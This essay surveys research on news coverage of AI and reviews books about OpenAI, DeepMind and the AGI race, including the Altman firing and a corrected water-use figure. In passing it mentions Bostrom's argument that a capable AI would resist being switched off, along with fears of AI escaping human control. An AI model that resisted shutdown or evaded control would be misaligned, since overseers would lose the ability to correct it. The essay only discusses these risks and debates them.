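Piper and Pearman (2026), in *The Many Morals of AI*, tried to measure the lessons that news stories imply, which are harder to count than topics or tone. Only experiments can show whether readers learn these lessons. They began with 48,201 articles containing "AI" or "artificial intelligence", from 12 English-language news organisations in North America, China, India and the Middle East. Many of these articles had little to do with artificial intelligence, including some about Air India.

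A language model listed the three central topics of each article, and Piper and Pearman kept the 8,924 articles in which AI was one of them. For comparison, they randomly picked 1,000 of the remaining articles from each region, 4,000 in total, to show how the same news organisations cover other topics.

Piper and Pearman then used two language models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, to state the moral of each story in a sentence and reduce it to a few keywords. When people checked a sample, they judged 96% of GPT-4o's keywords and 82% of Gemini's to be at least moderately relevant. Piper and Pearman classed a story as cautionary if any of its keywords appeared on a list of 13, including "risk", "privacy" and "accountability". The list is rather generous, since it also contains "trust" and "responsibility", so an article praising a company for behaving responsibly could count as a cautionary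 tale.

By this measure, AI stories in North America were 15.1 percentage points more likely to have a cautionary moral than those elsewhere. The morals of the North American stories were more often about scepticism, exploitation and greed, and less often about progress, prosperity and cooperation.

The comparison articles suggest that North American journalists write gloomily about everything, rather than being unusually worried about AI. The models rated 33.1% of North American AI stories as negative, compared with between 12.8% and 14.7% in the other regions. For the comparison articles, the figure was 40.8% in North America and between 14.9% and 24.5% elsewhere. North American newspapers were therefore less negative about AI than about the rest of the news.

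Piper and Pearman then adjusted the 15.1-point gap for the tone of each AI story, in effect comparing stories of similar tone. The gap shrank to 5.0 points. It stayed between 3.9 and 6.3 points when they left out each newspaper in turn, so no single newspaper explains it. They concluded that most, but not all, of the extra caution is associated with a general habit of negativity.

This adjustment is weaker evidence than it looks. It uses the tone of the AI stories themselves, and the instructions in the paper's appendix asked the models whether each story represented AI positively or negatively. If a newspaper writes gloomily about AI because its reporters think AI is dangerous, adjusting for the gloom would remove much of the concern that the researchers wanted to measure, and 5.0 points would be too low. The comparison articles are better evidence of general negativity, though it is odd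 to ask how a story about something else represents AI.

The differences between regions may also reflect limits on what some newspapers can print. *China Daily*, one of the two Chinese newspapers in the sample, is state-owned. Piper and Pearman published their paper in October 2026, but the newest article in their sample is from September 9, 2024. They expect the pattern to last because a newspaper's general tone changes slowly, but AI has changed a great deal since then.

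### Which dangers make the news

News stories that warn about AI may have nothing to do with AGI. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) used a language model to find and sort the harms described in English-language news from 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024. Of the 16,312 articles that reported some harm, 50.6% mentioned "societal risks", such as lost jobs and political deception, and 32.9% mentioned legal risks and violations of rights, such as discrimination. Only 7.24% mentioned existential risks, a category that included loss of control, and these made up less than 3% of all the AI articles collected.

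The model's sorting often differed from that of human coders, and Allaham and colleagues dropped six of their 12 categories because it performed badly on them. One of the six was about structure and power, so their figures don't measure how often newspapers discussed the concentration of power in a few companies or governments.

*The AI Technopanic and Its Effects*, which warns that frightening rhetoric could lead politicians to stifle useful inventions, asserts that existential risk "gets most of the attention" while other risks are downplayed. This common complaint is hard to reconcile with the 7% figure, even allowing for a wide margin of error. Nicholas Diakopoulos, one of the three researchers behind the figure, had himself complained in 2023 about "the Hollywood-ification of the public's understanding of AI", according to Freethink.

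A count of articles treats a magazine cover and a three-paragraph item as equal, so it could understate the influence of stories about extinction, which may attract more readers or stay with them longer. Showing that would require evidence about readers, and it still wouldn't support the complaint that the press writes about little besides extinction.

The dangers people read about depend partly on where they live. In *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) sorted 12,385 articles from six countries about AI's harms. Social, economic and environmental harms appeared in 44.6% of the South African articles but only 25.1% of the Israeli ones. Malicious use was most prominent in Australia (38.6%) and least prominent in the United States (31.1%).

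American outlets also differed by politics, sometimes within a single category. Malicious use appeared in similar shares of articles from right-wing outlets (43.1%) and left-wing outlets (36.2%), but right-wing outlets often meant that the government or technology companies might use AI to promote left-wing ideas, while left-wing outlets meant that AI might spread extremist content and conspiracy theories.

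Coverage of AI safety was also divided, with left-wing outlets writing about chatbots with weak safeguards and right-wing outlets about AI escaping control or wiping out humanity. The right-wing sample was small, at about 460 articles, and the difference in the 27-country study was modest: existential risks appeared in 9.1% of right-wing articles and 6.8% of left-wing ones. Still, the pattern may surprise anyone who thinks of worry about AI as a left-wing cause. It also suggests that people who agree that AI is dangerous may disagree on the remedy, since a reader who fears that officials will use AI to censor conservatives has little reason to want a regulator with more power over it.

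### How coverage can follow industry and still warn

The findings about sources and the findings about caution conflict less than they seem to, partly because a reporter can quote an executive and still raise doubts. Three-quarters of the articles that Vicsek and colleagues studied cited people from companies, and about 30% of those articles still put more emphasis on AI's downsides.

The studies also cover different years. Brennen and colleagues' count dates from 2018, when AI news was mostly about new products. Nielsen cites a review in which Saba Rebecca Brause and others looked at 30 studies and found mostly positive, business-minded coverage, but most of that research predates the chatbot boom. The sentences about danger that Ryazanov and colleagues collected show how much changed within a few months.

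North American newspapers drew more cautionary lessons about AI than newspapers in China, India and the Middle East, but about two-thirds of their AI stories were still neutral or positive. This helps explain why researchers in Canada, whom Nielsen also cites, could call technology news there "techno-optimistic" even though Piper and Pearman's North American group included a Canadian newspaper.

Some of the warnings come from the AI industry. AlgorithmWatch's *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* argues that executives talk about the end of civilisation to draw attention away from the harm their products already do. It observes that even the nuclear power industry, which has real catastrophes to worry about, always played down its risks. On this view, an article that reports an executive's warning helps the company distract the public from that harm.

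The essay *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?* found that the heads of the largest technology companies generally dismissed the idea that AI could cause human extinction, with Elon Musk the only exception. Satya Nadella of Microsoft said in 2023 that he was "not at all worried about AGI showing up". The leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, by contrast, had signed the extinction statement. If talk of extinction were simply good for business, one would expect the richest companies to do more of it. The argument that AI could cause extinction is also older than OpenAI and Anthropic, as Bostrom's paperclip example shows.

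That makes a coordinated strategy unlikely, though an individual executive may well have noticed that a frightening product sounds like a powerful one. Whatever the motive, an article that quotes one executive promising a cure for cancer and another warning of extinction will look balanced even though both work in the same industry. Coverage is most likely to leave out the people who would have to write or enforce a law. Only 35 of the 208 articles in Vicsek and colleagues' sample cited a politician or official.

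### Should reporters believe that AGI is coming?

Reporters who depend on insiders have to decide how far to trust them. In the spring of 2025, several prominent journalists said publicly that insiders had persuaded them. Ezra Klein of the *New York Times* wrote that people from AI laboratories and the government kept telling him "It's really about to happen" and expected AGI within two or three years. His colleague Kevin Roose, who has since written a book about the race to build AGI, argued that most people were underestimating AI. The technology writer Casey Newton and Joshua Rothman of the *New Yorker* took similar positions.

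The critic Max Read disagreed in *Q&A* (2025), an interview in the *Columbia Journalism Review*. He said the term AGI has no widely accepted, measurable definition and leads people to imagine a single moment when the machine wakes up, as in *Frankenstein*. He argued that companies and governments are already adopting AI gradually, and that reporters should pay attention to that process.

Read also pointed out that some people profit from the idea. A company that seems about to transform the economy can raise money more easily, and OpenAI's contract with Microsoft at the time allowed OpenAI to end the partnership once its board declared that the company had achieved AGI. He thought journalists who adopt the industry's vocabulary become part of the industry. In response to the claim that the press underestimated AI, he said the best-known technology columnists at the largest newspapers were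 all believers.

Read told CJR that he liked the comparison of language models to the printing press, which would make them one of the most important inventions in history. But he objected to the idea that companies were building a new kind of mind, and to reporters who repeated it.

Klein and Roose have so far been closer to right about the pace of progress than those who disagreed with them. AI has advanced faster since then than most people expected, and the two or three years Klein mentioned have not yet passed. The insiders who spoke to him had an interest in sounding impressive, but some had also seen systems that the public had not.

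Read's complaint about the word "AGI" has held up better, because whether Klein's sources turn out to be right may depend on whose definition one uses. Reporters could avoid this problem by asking sources to predict which specific tasks AI will be able to do. If a lab's chief executive says that AGI is two years away, the reporter can ask which jobs it will be able to do by then and what evidence supports the date, and then ask someone who does not work for an AI company to assess the answer.

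## Two books about OpenAI: The Optimist and Empire of AI

Keach Hagey of the *Wall Street Journal* and Karen Hao, a former editor at *MIT Technology Review*, each published a book about OpenAI on May 20, 2025. They had time to check what insiders said, much of which a reporter on a deadline has to take on trust. Hagey and Hao largely agree about why the company's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. But they draw such different lessons from OpenAI's history that someone who read only Hagey's *The Optimist* would probably want something different done about AGI than someone who read only Hao's *Empire of AI*.

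### How the authors got their information

Hagey's *The Optimist* (2025) is a biography of Altman, written with his cooperation. Her British publisher mentions more than 200 interviews, while the description in InCom-UAB's *The Optimist* gives more than 250, including some with Altman's family. She follows him from his childhood in St. Louis to Loopt, a location-sharing company he started as a student, then to Y Combinator, which funds and advises new companies, and finally to OpenAI.

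Shakeel Hashim, who had complained that journalists dismissed AGI, compared the two books in Transformer's *Book Review*. He was most struck by how little Altman had changed over the course of Hagey's account. Senior managers at Loopt told its board that Altman sometimes said things that weren't true, and a dozen of them later wanted a new chief executive. At Y Combinator, one of the founders was so hurt to learn how much time Altman was spending on OpenAI that she reportedly did not speak to him for years.

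Hao had less help. Deck (2025) recounts in *The True Threat of OpenAI* that OpenAI refused to speak to her for three years after she profiled it, and later withdrew an invitation to interview employees at its headquarters. She still interviewed more than 90 current and former OpenAI executives and employees, along with dozens of competitors and critics, and drew on company memos and internal messages. She also met people in Kenya and Colombia who label data for AI companies, and people in Chile and Uruguay fighting planned data centres. Her central claim is that OpenAI and its rivals are modern empires.

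Both kinds of access have drawbacks. Hashim thought Hagey sometimes let Altman have the last word, especially about the agreements OpenAI used to stop former employees from criticising it. Hao was harsher about the same episode. But a writer shut out by a company depends on whoever is willing to talk, and people with grievances are often the most willing.

### Why the board fired Altman

OpenAI began as a nonprofit and later added a commercial arm, which the nonprofit's board controlled. On November 17, 2023, the board fired Altman on a video call and said publicly only that he had not been "consistently candid". People guessed that he had broken the law, that the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, wanted his power, or that effective altruists who feared AI had plotted against him. Employees revolted and investors pressured the board. Altman was back within about a week, and most of the directors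 who had voted to fire him lost their seats.

The blogger Zvi went through Hagey's explanation in detail in *OpenAI #12*, after the *Wall Street Journal* published an extract. The trouble started with two senior executives, Sutskever and Mira Murati. Murati complained that whenever she disagreed with another executive, who nominally reported to her, Altman let that executive go over her head. When she raised this with Altman, he began bringing the head of human resources to their private meetings. Sutskever collected dozens of examples of alleged lies and other bad behaviour, mostly backed by screenshots from Murati.

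The independent directors also had complaints. Altman told them that a joint safety board had approved three additions to GPT-4, but one director, Helen Toner, found that it had approved only one. He did not tell them that Microsoft had begun testing GPT-4 in India without the safety board's approval, as Sydney, the chatbot that later urged a columnist to leave his wife. Hetzner (2024) reports in *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* that Toner said the directors found out about ChatGPT on Twitter. Altman also told Sutskever that another director, Tasha McCauley, wanted Toner off the board because of an article Toner had written, but McCauley had not said this.

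Hao independently confirmed nearly all of this. She also reports that several senior executives described Altman's behaviour as abuse and manipulation, and that he seems to have lied to the directors while they were confronting him about lying.

The directors lost partly because they gave the public almost no reasons for firing Altman. They were trying to protect Murati, who had given them much of their information. But they gave her no reasons either, even as they asked her to run the company. She turned against them, and the employees sided with Altman.

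The firing was more connected to fear of AI than Zvi says. He insists the two were unrelated, and he is right that there was no plot, but two of the complaints were about whether a safety review had taken place. To anyone worried about AGI, it is a safety problem when a chief executive misleads his board about safety reviews.

The explanation for Altman's firing changed as people passed it on. Hagey's extract opens with a dinner at which the investor Peter Thiel warns Altman that safety advocates will destroy OpenAI. Zvi feared that many readers would stop there and believe the story that the rest of the extract disproves. Al-Sibai's *This Appears to Be Why Sam Altman Actually Got Fired by OpenAI* listed "power struggles" first among the causes. After interviewing Hao, de Haro wrote in *How AI Companies Became Empires* that a dispute over mission and revenue had built up until it led to the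 firing. There was such a dispute, but the cause Hagey and Hao spent months documenting was that the people who worked most closely with Altman had stopped believing him.

### What each book would have a reader change

If Altman has misled colleagues at one company after another, the obvious remedy is to put someone else in charge. A founder-centred narrative leads to this kind of conclusion, and Hashim concluded that Altman should not be trusted to develop AGI. Hagey's narrative is a good one, since Altman's character does explain why his own executives rebelled.

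It doesn't explain why the rebellion failed. Altman used to reassure people by saying "the board can fire me. That's important." The board did fire him, but it couldn't keep him out because employees and investors wanted him back. An honest chief executive with the same support could have defied the board just as easily. Someone who notices this will want an outside authority that a company's staff and investors cannot overrule, whoever runs the company.

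Hao puts less weight on Altman himself. She thinks another chief executive would also build ever larger models, because the whole industry now does. In the prologue, which a bookseller published as *An Excerpt from Empire of AI*, she calls on lawmakers to pass stronger rules on privacy, transparency and intellectual property, human rights groups to press for minimum pay for data workers, and funders to support different kinds of AI research. De Haro adds antitrust action and democratic control over where companies build data centres.

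Most of the measures on Hao's list would not have helped the directors in 2023. Transparency rules might have helped if they had required OpenAI to record which safety reviews it had completed. But Hao designed the list for a different problem, which the comparison with empires explains.

### The argument that AI companies are empires

In *Why AI Companies Are 'Modern-Day Empires'* (Kuo, 2025), Hao set out the features of an empire, one of which is that it claims resources that are not its own. AI companies train their models on the work of writers and artists, and on the posts of billions of people who never agreed to it. They also need land, energy and water for their data centres.

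Hao compares OpenAI to an empire partly because she says it exploits labour. Deck retells the story of Mophat Okinyi, a Kenyan whose employer had a contract with OpenAI. He read sexual text, much of it violent and some of it about children, so that OpenAI could build a filter to block such material. He had to review 15,000 pieces a month for less than $13 a day. He became depressed, which contributed to his wife's decision to leave him. Hao extends the criticism to AGI itself. OpenAI defines AGI as a system that would do better than people at most economically valuable work, so she says the company intends to replace workers.

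Hao argues that AI companies control knowledge, as empires do. Over the past decade the companies have hired many of the field's researchers away from universities. She told Drilled, a climate news outlet, that before ChatGPT even company researchers expected to publish their work. OpenAI became secretive, arguing that openness was dangerous, and its rivals did the same. As a result, she says, outsiders cannot check what companies claim about their own systems.

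Finally, empires need a justification, and they usually cite both a wicked rival and a civilising mission. AI companies use China as the rival and AGI as the mission. TechCrunch's *Karen Hao on the Empire of AI* explains that AGI plays the part Christianity played for European colonists, who promised to save souls while they took resources.

Hao thinks AGI suits this purpose because nobody has to define it. She told Drilled that Altman describes it to Congress as a cure for cancer and a solution to climate change, to chief executives as an employee they can rent, and to consumers as a friend or assistant. She calls belief in AGI a religion with two factions, "boomers" who expect utopia and "doomers" who expect disaster, and says each concludes that its own side must control AGI. In an interview with the AI Now Institute, which also argues against talk of AGI, she said that companies use the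 fear of AI going rogue to justify that control.

Hao concludes that the damage is a choice, because she thinks society could have AI's benefits without gigantic models. She often cites AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins. It won its developers a Nobel Prize, and they trained it on a fairly modest number of chips.

Hao's reporting on labour is the strongest part of her case, and even Hashim, who disliked the argument, called her reporting exemplary. But her premises depend on each other less than the word "empire" suggests. OpenAI's contractor may have treated Okinyi shamefully, but that isn't evidence for or against the possibility that a future system will escape human control.

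### Does the comparison hold?

Hao admits that AI companies have not engaged in the "overt violence and brutality" of colonial rule, but Hashim still thought she drew the comparison too freely. He objected in particular to a passage likening the AI boom to the cotton gin, which intensified slavery, because he felt the passage risked trivialising slavery.

The Ideas Letter's *Digital Bandung* calls Hao's book "tremendously insightful" but objects to its empire metaphor. It argues that real empires mostly governed through local middlemen and shared authority with them, though readers may picture a single overwhelming power. Colonised people also knew they were colonised, whereas people whose data a company collects often have to be told. Users get something they enjoy in return, and more than half of Americans have money in large technology companies through shares or pensions. The essay concludes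 that the word "empire" stirs up useful anger but explains little.

In a partial answer, Hao told Big Think that the closest parallel is the British East India Company, which the Crown encouraged and eventually took over, and she thinks the US government now treats AI companies similarly. That is a better comparison than the cotton gin, since a private company did conquer much of India. But it doesn't answer The Ideas Letter's practical point. Hao likes to say that when people rise, empires fall. Nation-states usually replaced empires, so the lesson may be that governments need their own digital systems, as Brazil is trying to build, rather than that citizens need to revolt.

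### Does it answer the arguments about risk?

The more serious gap concerns AGI. Hao told Kuo that there is "no evidentiary basis" for either the boomers' claims or the doomers'. In Scientific American's *OpenAI’s Secrets are Revealed in Empire of AI*, she said she did not believe AI would develop agency of its own. She cited a survey in which about 75% of long-standing researchers outside industry did not think the field was on a path to AGI. She called AGI a "tiny possibility", but a possibility isn't tiny if a quarter of such researchers may take it seriously. AI has also improved a great deal since she finished the book in January 2025.

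Hashim criticizes Hao for rejecting AGI on the grounds that nobody can define intelligence. Most definitions of AGI, including OpenAI's, avoid that difficulty by describing what a system can do. An employer can find out whether a machine can do an accountant's job without knowing what intelligence is. Hao herself relies on OpenAI's definition when she says the company wants to replace workers. She could correctly reply that companies can cut many jobs with systems well short of AGI, but that reply makes the technology sound too powerful to be merely an excuse for raising money.

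Calling a belief religious doesn't show that it is wrong, though it may explain why people hold it. Bostrom's argument that a capable machine would resist being switched off has specific steps, and a critic has to say which one fails. Hao's description of doomers also doesn't fit all of them. Yudkowsky, for example, wants a worldwide ban on building superintelligence, not control of it by his own side.

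Hao makes her best argument when she asks how long people should put up with real harms for the sake of benefits that may never arrive. This is a good reply to an executive who justifies burning more gas today by saying that AGI will repair the climate. It has no force against people who think AGI would be a catastrophe, since they also want the companies to slow down. They and critics like Hao could support some of the same laws.

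### A figure that was wrong by a factor of a thousand

One of Hao's main examples of a claimed resource is water. In Cerrillos, on the edge of Santiago, residents fought Google's plan to build a data centre during a long drought. Hao wrote that the data centre could use more than a thousand times as much water as the town's entire population of about 88,000.

Andy Masley, who runs an effective altruism organisation in Washington, noticed that Hao's figure for the town's water use could not be right. In *Empire of AI is wildly misleading*, Masley (2025) calculated from her endnote that the figure implied each resident used about a fifth of a litre a day, which is not enough to drink, let alone wash with. He guessed that someone had confused litres with cubic metres, each of which is 1,000 litres.

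He was right. Hao (2025) published a correction on December 17, thanked Masley and took full responsibility. A government document had given the town's residential water use in "litros", but the numbers were in cubic metres.

| | As first printed | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Data centre's maximum use per year | 5,329,584,000 litres | 5,329,584,000 litres |
| Cerrillos residents' use in 2019 | 5,097,946 litres | 5,097,946,720 litres |
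| Data centre's use compared with the town's | 1,045 times | 1.045 times |
| Use per resident per day | 0.16 litres | 159 litres |

Hao told Masley that the number had seemed strange to her, and that a Chilean colleague had asked the water agency whether it had mixed up its units. The agency never replied. Hao and her colleague then asked journalists and organisations who had followed the dispute, who confirmed the number but may well have been relying on the same document. Dividing the number by the population would have been a better check than asking more people.

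Hao also corrected a sentence saying that the whole AI industry could "consume" 1.1 to 1.7 trillion gallons of fresh water a year by 2027, changing the verb to "use". Much of that water would pass through power stations and return to the river it came from. The study she cited projected that AI would consume, meaning evaporate, only about a tenth of it.

Hao and Masley still disagree about the data centre. The figure for its water use is the most that Google could have drawn, and Masley expects that it would have used about a fifth of that, because another Google site with a similar permit did. He estimates that it would have added 3% to the demand on a water system serving 650,000 people. (He makes an arithmetic error of his own, since 3.8 million litres a day comes to 1.39 billion a year, not 1.77 billion, but the answer still rounds to 3%.) Hao replies that nobody knows how far to lower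 the figure for a centre that does not exist, and that companies sometimes ask for more water later. In her corrected sentence, she writes that the centre "could use" more water than the town, which is accurate, but many readers will mistake the maximum for a forecast.

The original figure went uncorrected for six months in a bestseller that four fact-checkers had worked on and several leading newspapers had recommended. Hao repeated it in an interview with Tech Policy Press, so it also reached people who had not read the book. The Algorithmic Bridge's *Why the AI Water Issue Has Nothing to Do With Water* says the book helped to popularise concern about AI's water use. That is plausible, but nobody has measured the effect, and many other journalists were writing about data centres and drought.

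The correction became distorted too. The Carnegie Endowment advertised a podcast by Bateman and Masley (2026) as explaining why a bestselling book "overestimated AI's water use by one thousand times". Hao had instead understated the town's water use by a factor of a thousand. Her figure for the data centre never changed, and the comparison concerned a single proposed building.

Undark (2025) points out that a facility's request for as much water as all of a town's residents use is still serious during a drought. Someone who heard only that the number was wrong might also conclude that Cerrillos had nothing to complain about. Google dropped the plan after a court told it to reconsider the effects of climate change on the aquifer. Experts told Undark that data centres are not causing a national water crisis in the United States, but can be a big problem in places already short of water.

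### Is doom an advertisement?

Bender and Hanna's *The AI Con*, published the same month as Hao's book, argues more bluntly than she does that fear of AGI serves the companies. It opens with a meeting in late 2023 at which Senator Chuck Schumer asked his guests for their "p(doom)", the probability they gave to AI wiping out humanity. The answers ranged from 0 to 90%.

Bender and Hanna call this language "a ruse" that makes the builders of AI look almost godlike. Like AlgorithmWatch, they think it also distracts from harms that are already happening. Their examples include Robert Williams, a Black man whom Detroit police arrested in front of his young daughters because a facial recognition system had wrongly matched him to a thief.

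Hagey found some evidence that Altman knows how to use fear in this way. People worried that Loopt's app, which tracked its users' locations, would invade their privacy. Altman eagerly talked about the danger, presented Loopt as the company that took it seriously, and went to Washington to offer lawmakers help writing the rules. Hao thinks that OpenAI and its competitors did something similar in 2023, and that their warnings about future weapons and rogue systems drew politicians away from regulating existing models' effects on copyright, jobs and the environment.

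But many of the people giving the warnings have nothing to sell. Schumer's guests included staff from OpenAI and Anthropic, but also the academics Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Hinton had already left Google, and Yudkowsky's demand for a ban is unlikely to promote a product. Academics can have other motives, such as fame or research funding, but so can people who write books against AI.

OpenAI's later behaviour is also hard to reconcile with the theory that talk of doom is good advertising. According to Zvi, Altman talked less about danger after he returned in 2023, and began predicting that AGI would arrive without changing most people's lives very much.

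Hao's own reporting suggests that much of the fear is sincere. She interviewed people whose voices shook when they talked about AGI. At company retreats, Sutskever twice burned a wooden effigy representing a deceitful superintelligence. Hao told Drilled she had expected a wider gap between what such people say in public and what they believe. But she told Scientific American that she could not tell whether Altman was a believer or an opportunist.

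Even a sincere warning can make a company look impressive, particularly when a journalist prints it next to news of the company's latest model. Bender and Hanna are right that answers ranging from 0 to 90% show that experts have no agreed way of estimating the risk, but that disagreement is not a reason to settle on zero.

### What readers took from the books

Nobody seems to have surveyed readers before and after they read any of these books, so the evidence comes from people who chose to write about them. Reviewers of *The Optimist* mostly wrote about Altman. Publishers Weekly called Hagey's Altman "the ultimate comeback kid". One reader on Goodreads had wanted to know where OpenAI stood on alignment, the problem of making AI pursue the goals its makers intend, and found that Hagey barely mentioned it. Another thought the book came close to propaganda, even though many people in it accuse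 Altman of lying.

*The AI Con* may have been most persuasive to people who already agreed with it. In Reboot's *We read a lot of AI books so you don’t have to*, a reader who shared most of the book's politics found the prose "extremely grating" and doubted that the book would persuade anyone who knew the subject. The Kirkus review of *The AI Con* opened by telling readers that the bots probably won't kill them or save them. That claim is milder than Bender and Hanna's view that the whole question is a distraction.

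*Empire of AI* probably reached the most people. It was a *New York Times* bestseller and won the National Book Critics Circle Award for nonfiction, according to OPEX Society's *Empire of AI*. Hao told Scientific American that she mainly wanted readers to learn that people can still choose a different future for AI. A book club member, writing in I'd Rather Be Writing's *Book review of 'Empire of AI'*, was most interested in how many different things people in the book mean by AGI.

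Professional reviewers more often formed a view about which dangers deserve attention. Deck concluded that people should stop discussing AI safety in terms of hypotheticals, because the harms have already arrived. In reviews quoted on Hao's website, *Jacobin* agreed that it is wrong to focus on hypotheticals, and the *New Yorker* said the public should worry less about AI's supposed "sentience" and more about labour and the environment. These reviewers therefore passed on to their readers the conclusion that Hao did least to support. The reference to sentience is also misplaced, because the argument that AI could escape human control does not require a machine to feel anything.

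## The race told through its leaders: The Infinity Machine and The AGI Chronicles

Hagey and Hao wrote about OpenAI, but two 2026 books by writers with good access to the people in charge cover other companies trying to build AGI. *The Infinity Machine* (Mallaby, 2026), published in March, follows Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind in London in 2010 and sold it to Google four years later. *The AGI Chronicles* (Roose, 2026), published in October, covers the race among OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Both writers take seriously the idea that AGI could be disastrous, and they explain the race's origins largely through the stories of a few company leaders.

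### Hassabis's plan for a single laboratory

Sebastian Mallaby is a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, which says he talked to Hassabis for more than thirty hours. The Wire, an Indian news site, reports that he spent three years on the book and spoke to more than a hundred people inside and outside DeepMind.

Mallaby calls his introduction "The Sweetness", after a remark Geoffrey Hinton made to Nick Bostrom at the Royal Society in London. Hinton expected political systems to use AI to terrorise people, and Bostrom asked why he was then doing the research. Hinton said he could give the usual arguments, but the truth was that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet". If many researchers feel this way, convincing them that AI is dangerous will not be enough to stop them.

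Hassabis had a plan for handling the danger, according to *Book review: The Infinity Machine* on LessWrong, a forum popular with people who worry about AI. He wanted the best researchers to build AGI together in a secluded centre, rather like the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb. A single team could stop to fix a problem without the risk of losing a race to another company.

The plan depended on everyone else agreeing to join Hassabis's team or stay out of its way. Elon Musk and Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, heard DeepMind's plans at a meeting of its safety board and then backed a new competitor, OpenAI. Mallaby calls this a double-cross.

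By then Hassabis had also given up control of DeepMind by selling it to Google, mainly because Google could supply enough computing power. Facebook offered more money, but he turned it down after deciding that Mark Zuckerberg did not see why AI mattered more than virtual reality or 3D printing. Later, Hassabis and his co-founder Mustafa Suleyman tried to win back some independence by making DeepMind a separate company under Google's parent, Alphabet, like Alphabet's self-driving car business. Hassabis thought only a few details remained, but Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, refused because he expected AI to be central to search and cloud computing.

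The Wire lists other attempts at outside control that went no better: an independent panel that reviewed DeepMind's health care work, OpenAI's nonprofit board, the international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, and Hassabis's hope that a body like CERN, the European physics laboratory, would oversee the last steps to AGI. Hassabis told Mallaby that he would now settle for trying to be in the room for the important decisions.

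This was not much protection, and it was tested within months. In August 2026, Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) reported that Hassabis was stepping down as chief executive to become DeepMind's chairman. Three engineers told Fortune (2026) that power was moving from London to Google's headquarters in California. Google said Hassabis was taking on a larger role in science and long-term strategy, so he may well still take part in decisions, but Google controls whether he continues to.

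Mallaby also quotes Hinton's argument that there are no examples of less intelligent things controlling more intelligent ones. The LessWrong reviewer offers several, including a parasite that controls mice and cats that train people to feed them. Hinton did exaggerate, but the exceptions are not very comforting, because a cat that can get its owner to feed it still has no say in whether the family moves to another country.

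### What Mallaby's access may have cost

The Wire's reviewer praised the book but thought Mallaby's admiration for Hassabis sometimes turned into advocacy. The reviewer found the portrait of Altman less nuanced, and complained that Mallaby seemed to have made up his mind about Suleyman, who gives a very different account of why he left DeepMind. Mallaby's portrait of Hassabis is still unflattering in places. In The Wire's summary, Hassabis used a misconduct investigation as cover for pushing Suleyman out, when a conversation might have been enough. The LessWrong reviewer came away with a higher opinion of Suleyman, who had been the most eager of DeepMind's leaders to make Google accept an ethics and safety board.

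A more serious problem may be whom Mallaby left out. Spending thirty hours with a Nobel laureate can make an author too kind to him, but it can also lead the author to write mostly about what the laureate cares about. The Wire notes that Mallaby says little about the writers and artists whose work trained AI systems, or about the workers who review what those systems produce. People in poorer countries appear mostly as future beneficiaries of DeepMind's science. Hao, whom OpenAI refused to speak to, went to Kenya and Chile and met some of the people missing from Mallaby's book.

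Reviewers emphasized different parts of the book. Mallaby's British publisher quotes praise from the *Financial Times* for the portrait of Hassabis and from *The Times* for the "tension, the excitement and the joy" of the scientific chapters. Knowles (2026) began *Unravelling the infinite mysteries of physics*, a review for the *Spectator*, by asking whether AI can become godlike. The Wire's reviewers gave much more space to the failure of every plan for governing AGI, and their readers would have learned the most about AGI risk.

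A quotation can change as people repeat it. The LessWrong review quotes Hassabis telling Mallaby, five months after ChatGPT's release, that OpenAI and Microsoft had "literally parked the tanks on the lawn". TBPN Digest (2026), which summarizes an interview with Mallaby, places the tanks in Hassabis's front yard and dates the remark to the week ChatGPT went viral, though he may have used the line twice. In both versions he compares the competition to war, which makes slowing down sound like surrender.

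### Roose's account of the race

Roose drew on more than 150 interviews with insiders at the three companies, and on unpublished documents and research memos. He had already written about Wall Street and evangelical Christianity, and jasmi.news, whose author helped him with the new book, describes his books as studies of subcultures. He came to this one with a position, having argued in 2025 that most people were underestimating AGI.

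Roose's publisher defines AGI as a computer system "capable of outdoing humans at almost anything" and describes founders who hoped it would cure diseases, or feared it would kill everyone, and built it anyway. According to Kirkus Reviews (2026), Roose begins in 2015 and describes early systems that produced nonsense words. Researchers then bet that a model trained to predict the next word would have to learn a lot about the world to do it well. For example, knowing that glass breaks helps a model complete a sentence about a wine glass falling on a stone floor. The approach worked, and Roose writes that "the human monopoly on intelligence ended".

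Roose ends with a worry about loss of control, warning that people are "running out of time to align them with our values". Kirkus quotes the warning but also raises worries about misuse and concentrated power, mentioning the fear of AGI in the wrong hands and then the Pentagon's demand to use companies' models for "all lawful purposes".

Kirkus called the book the best single explainer of how AI came about. The review also wrongly expanded AGI as "artificial generative intelligence" and said that this would make machines "autonomous to some degree", which is already true of existing machines such as robot vacuum cleaners.

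Bacharach's review, *Is the Superintelligence Debate Over?* (2026), was more sceptical. He used a cheap version of ChatGPT to list the book's dozens of characters so he could keep track of them. He thinks people who call AI useless are wrong, but that the public is right to distrust executives who are "by turns messianic and apocalyptic". The *New Republic*, which published the review, added in the subtitle that the future is not set, even if machines soon surpass people.

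### The survivalist, the seller and the scientist

Six days after Roose's book came out, Axios published a much shorter version of it in a newsletter for chief executives. *How to think about the AI gods* (VandeHei, 2026) draws on the book and on Roose's interviews, especially one with the podcaster Derek Thompson, and reduces the race to the motives of three men.

Dario Amodei of Anthropic is the survivalist. He used to give new employees a history of the atomic bomb, and he has compared himself to Leo Szilard, the physicist who thought of the nuclear chain reaction, helped start the Manhattan Project and then fought to restrain the bomb's use. VandeHei advises seeing Amodei as a man who thinks he must build AGI before someone reckless does, though it is unclear whether that means China or Altman.

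Altman is the seller, who works out what people want and gives it to them, or seems to. VandeHei says this has helped him raise enormous sums, but that nobody is sure what he wants the money for. Hassabis is the scientist, a purist who doubted the method that made his rivals successful and now has to compete in a race he never wanted.

VandeHei's portraits are memorable, and a chief executive deciding which company to buy from may find them useful. But his portrait of Amodei leaves out how Szilard's fight ended. Szilard, who had thought of the chain reaction, failed to restrain the bomb, and his wishes counted for very little once the government had it.

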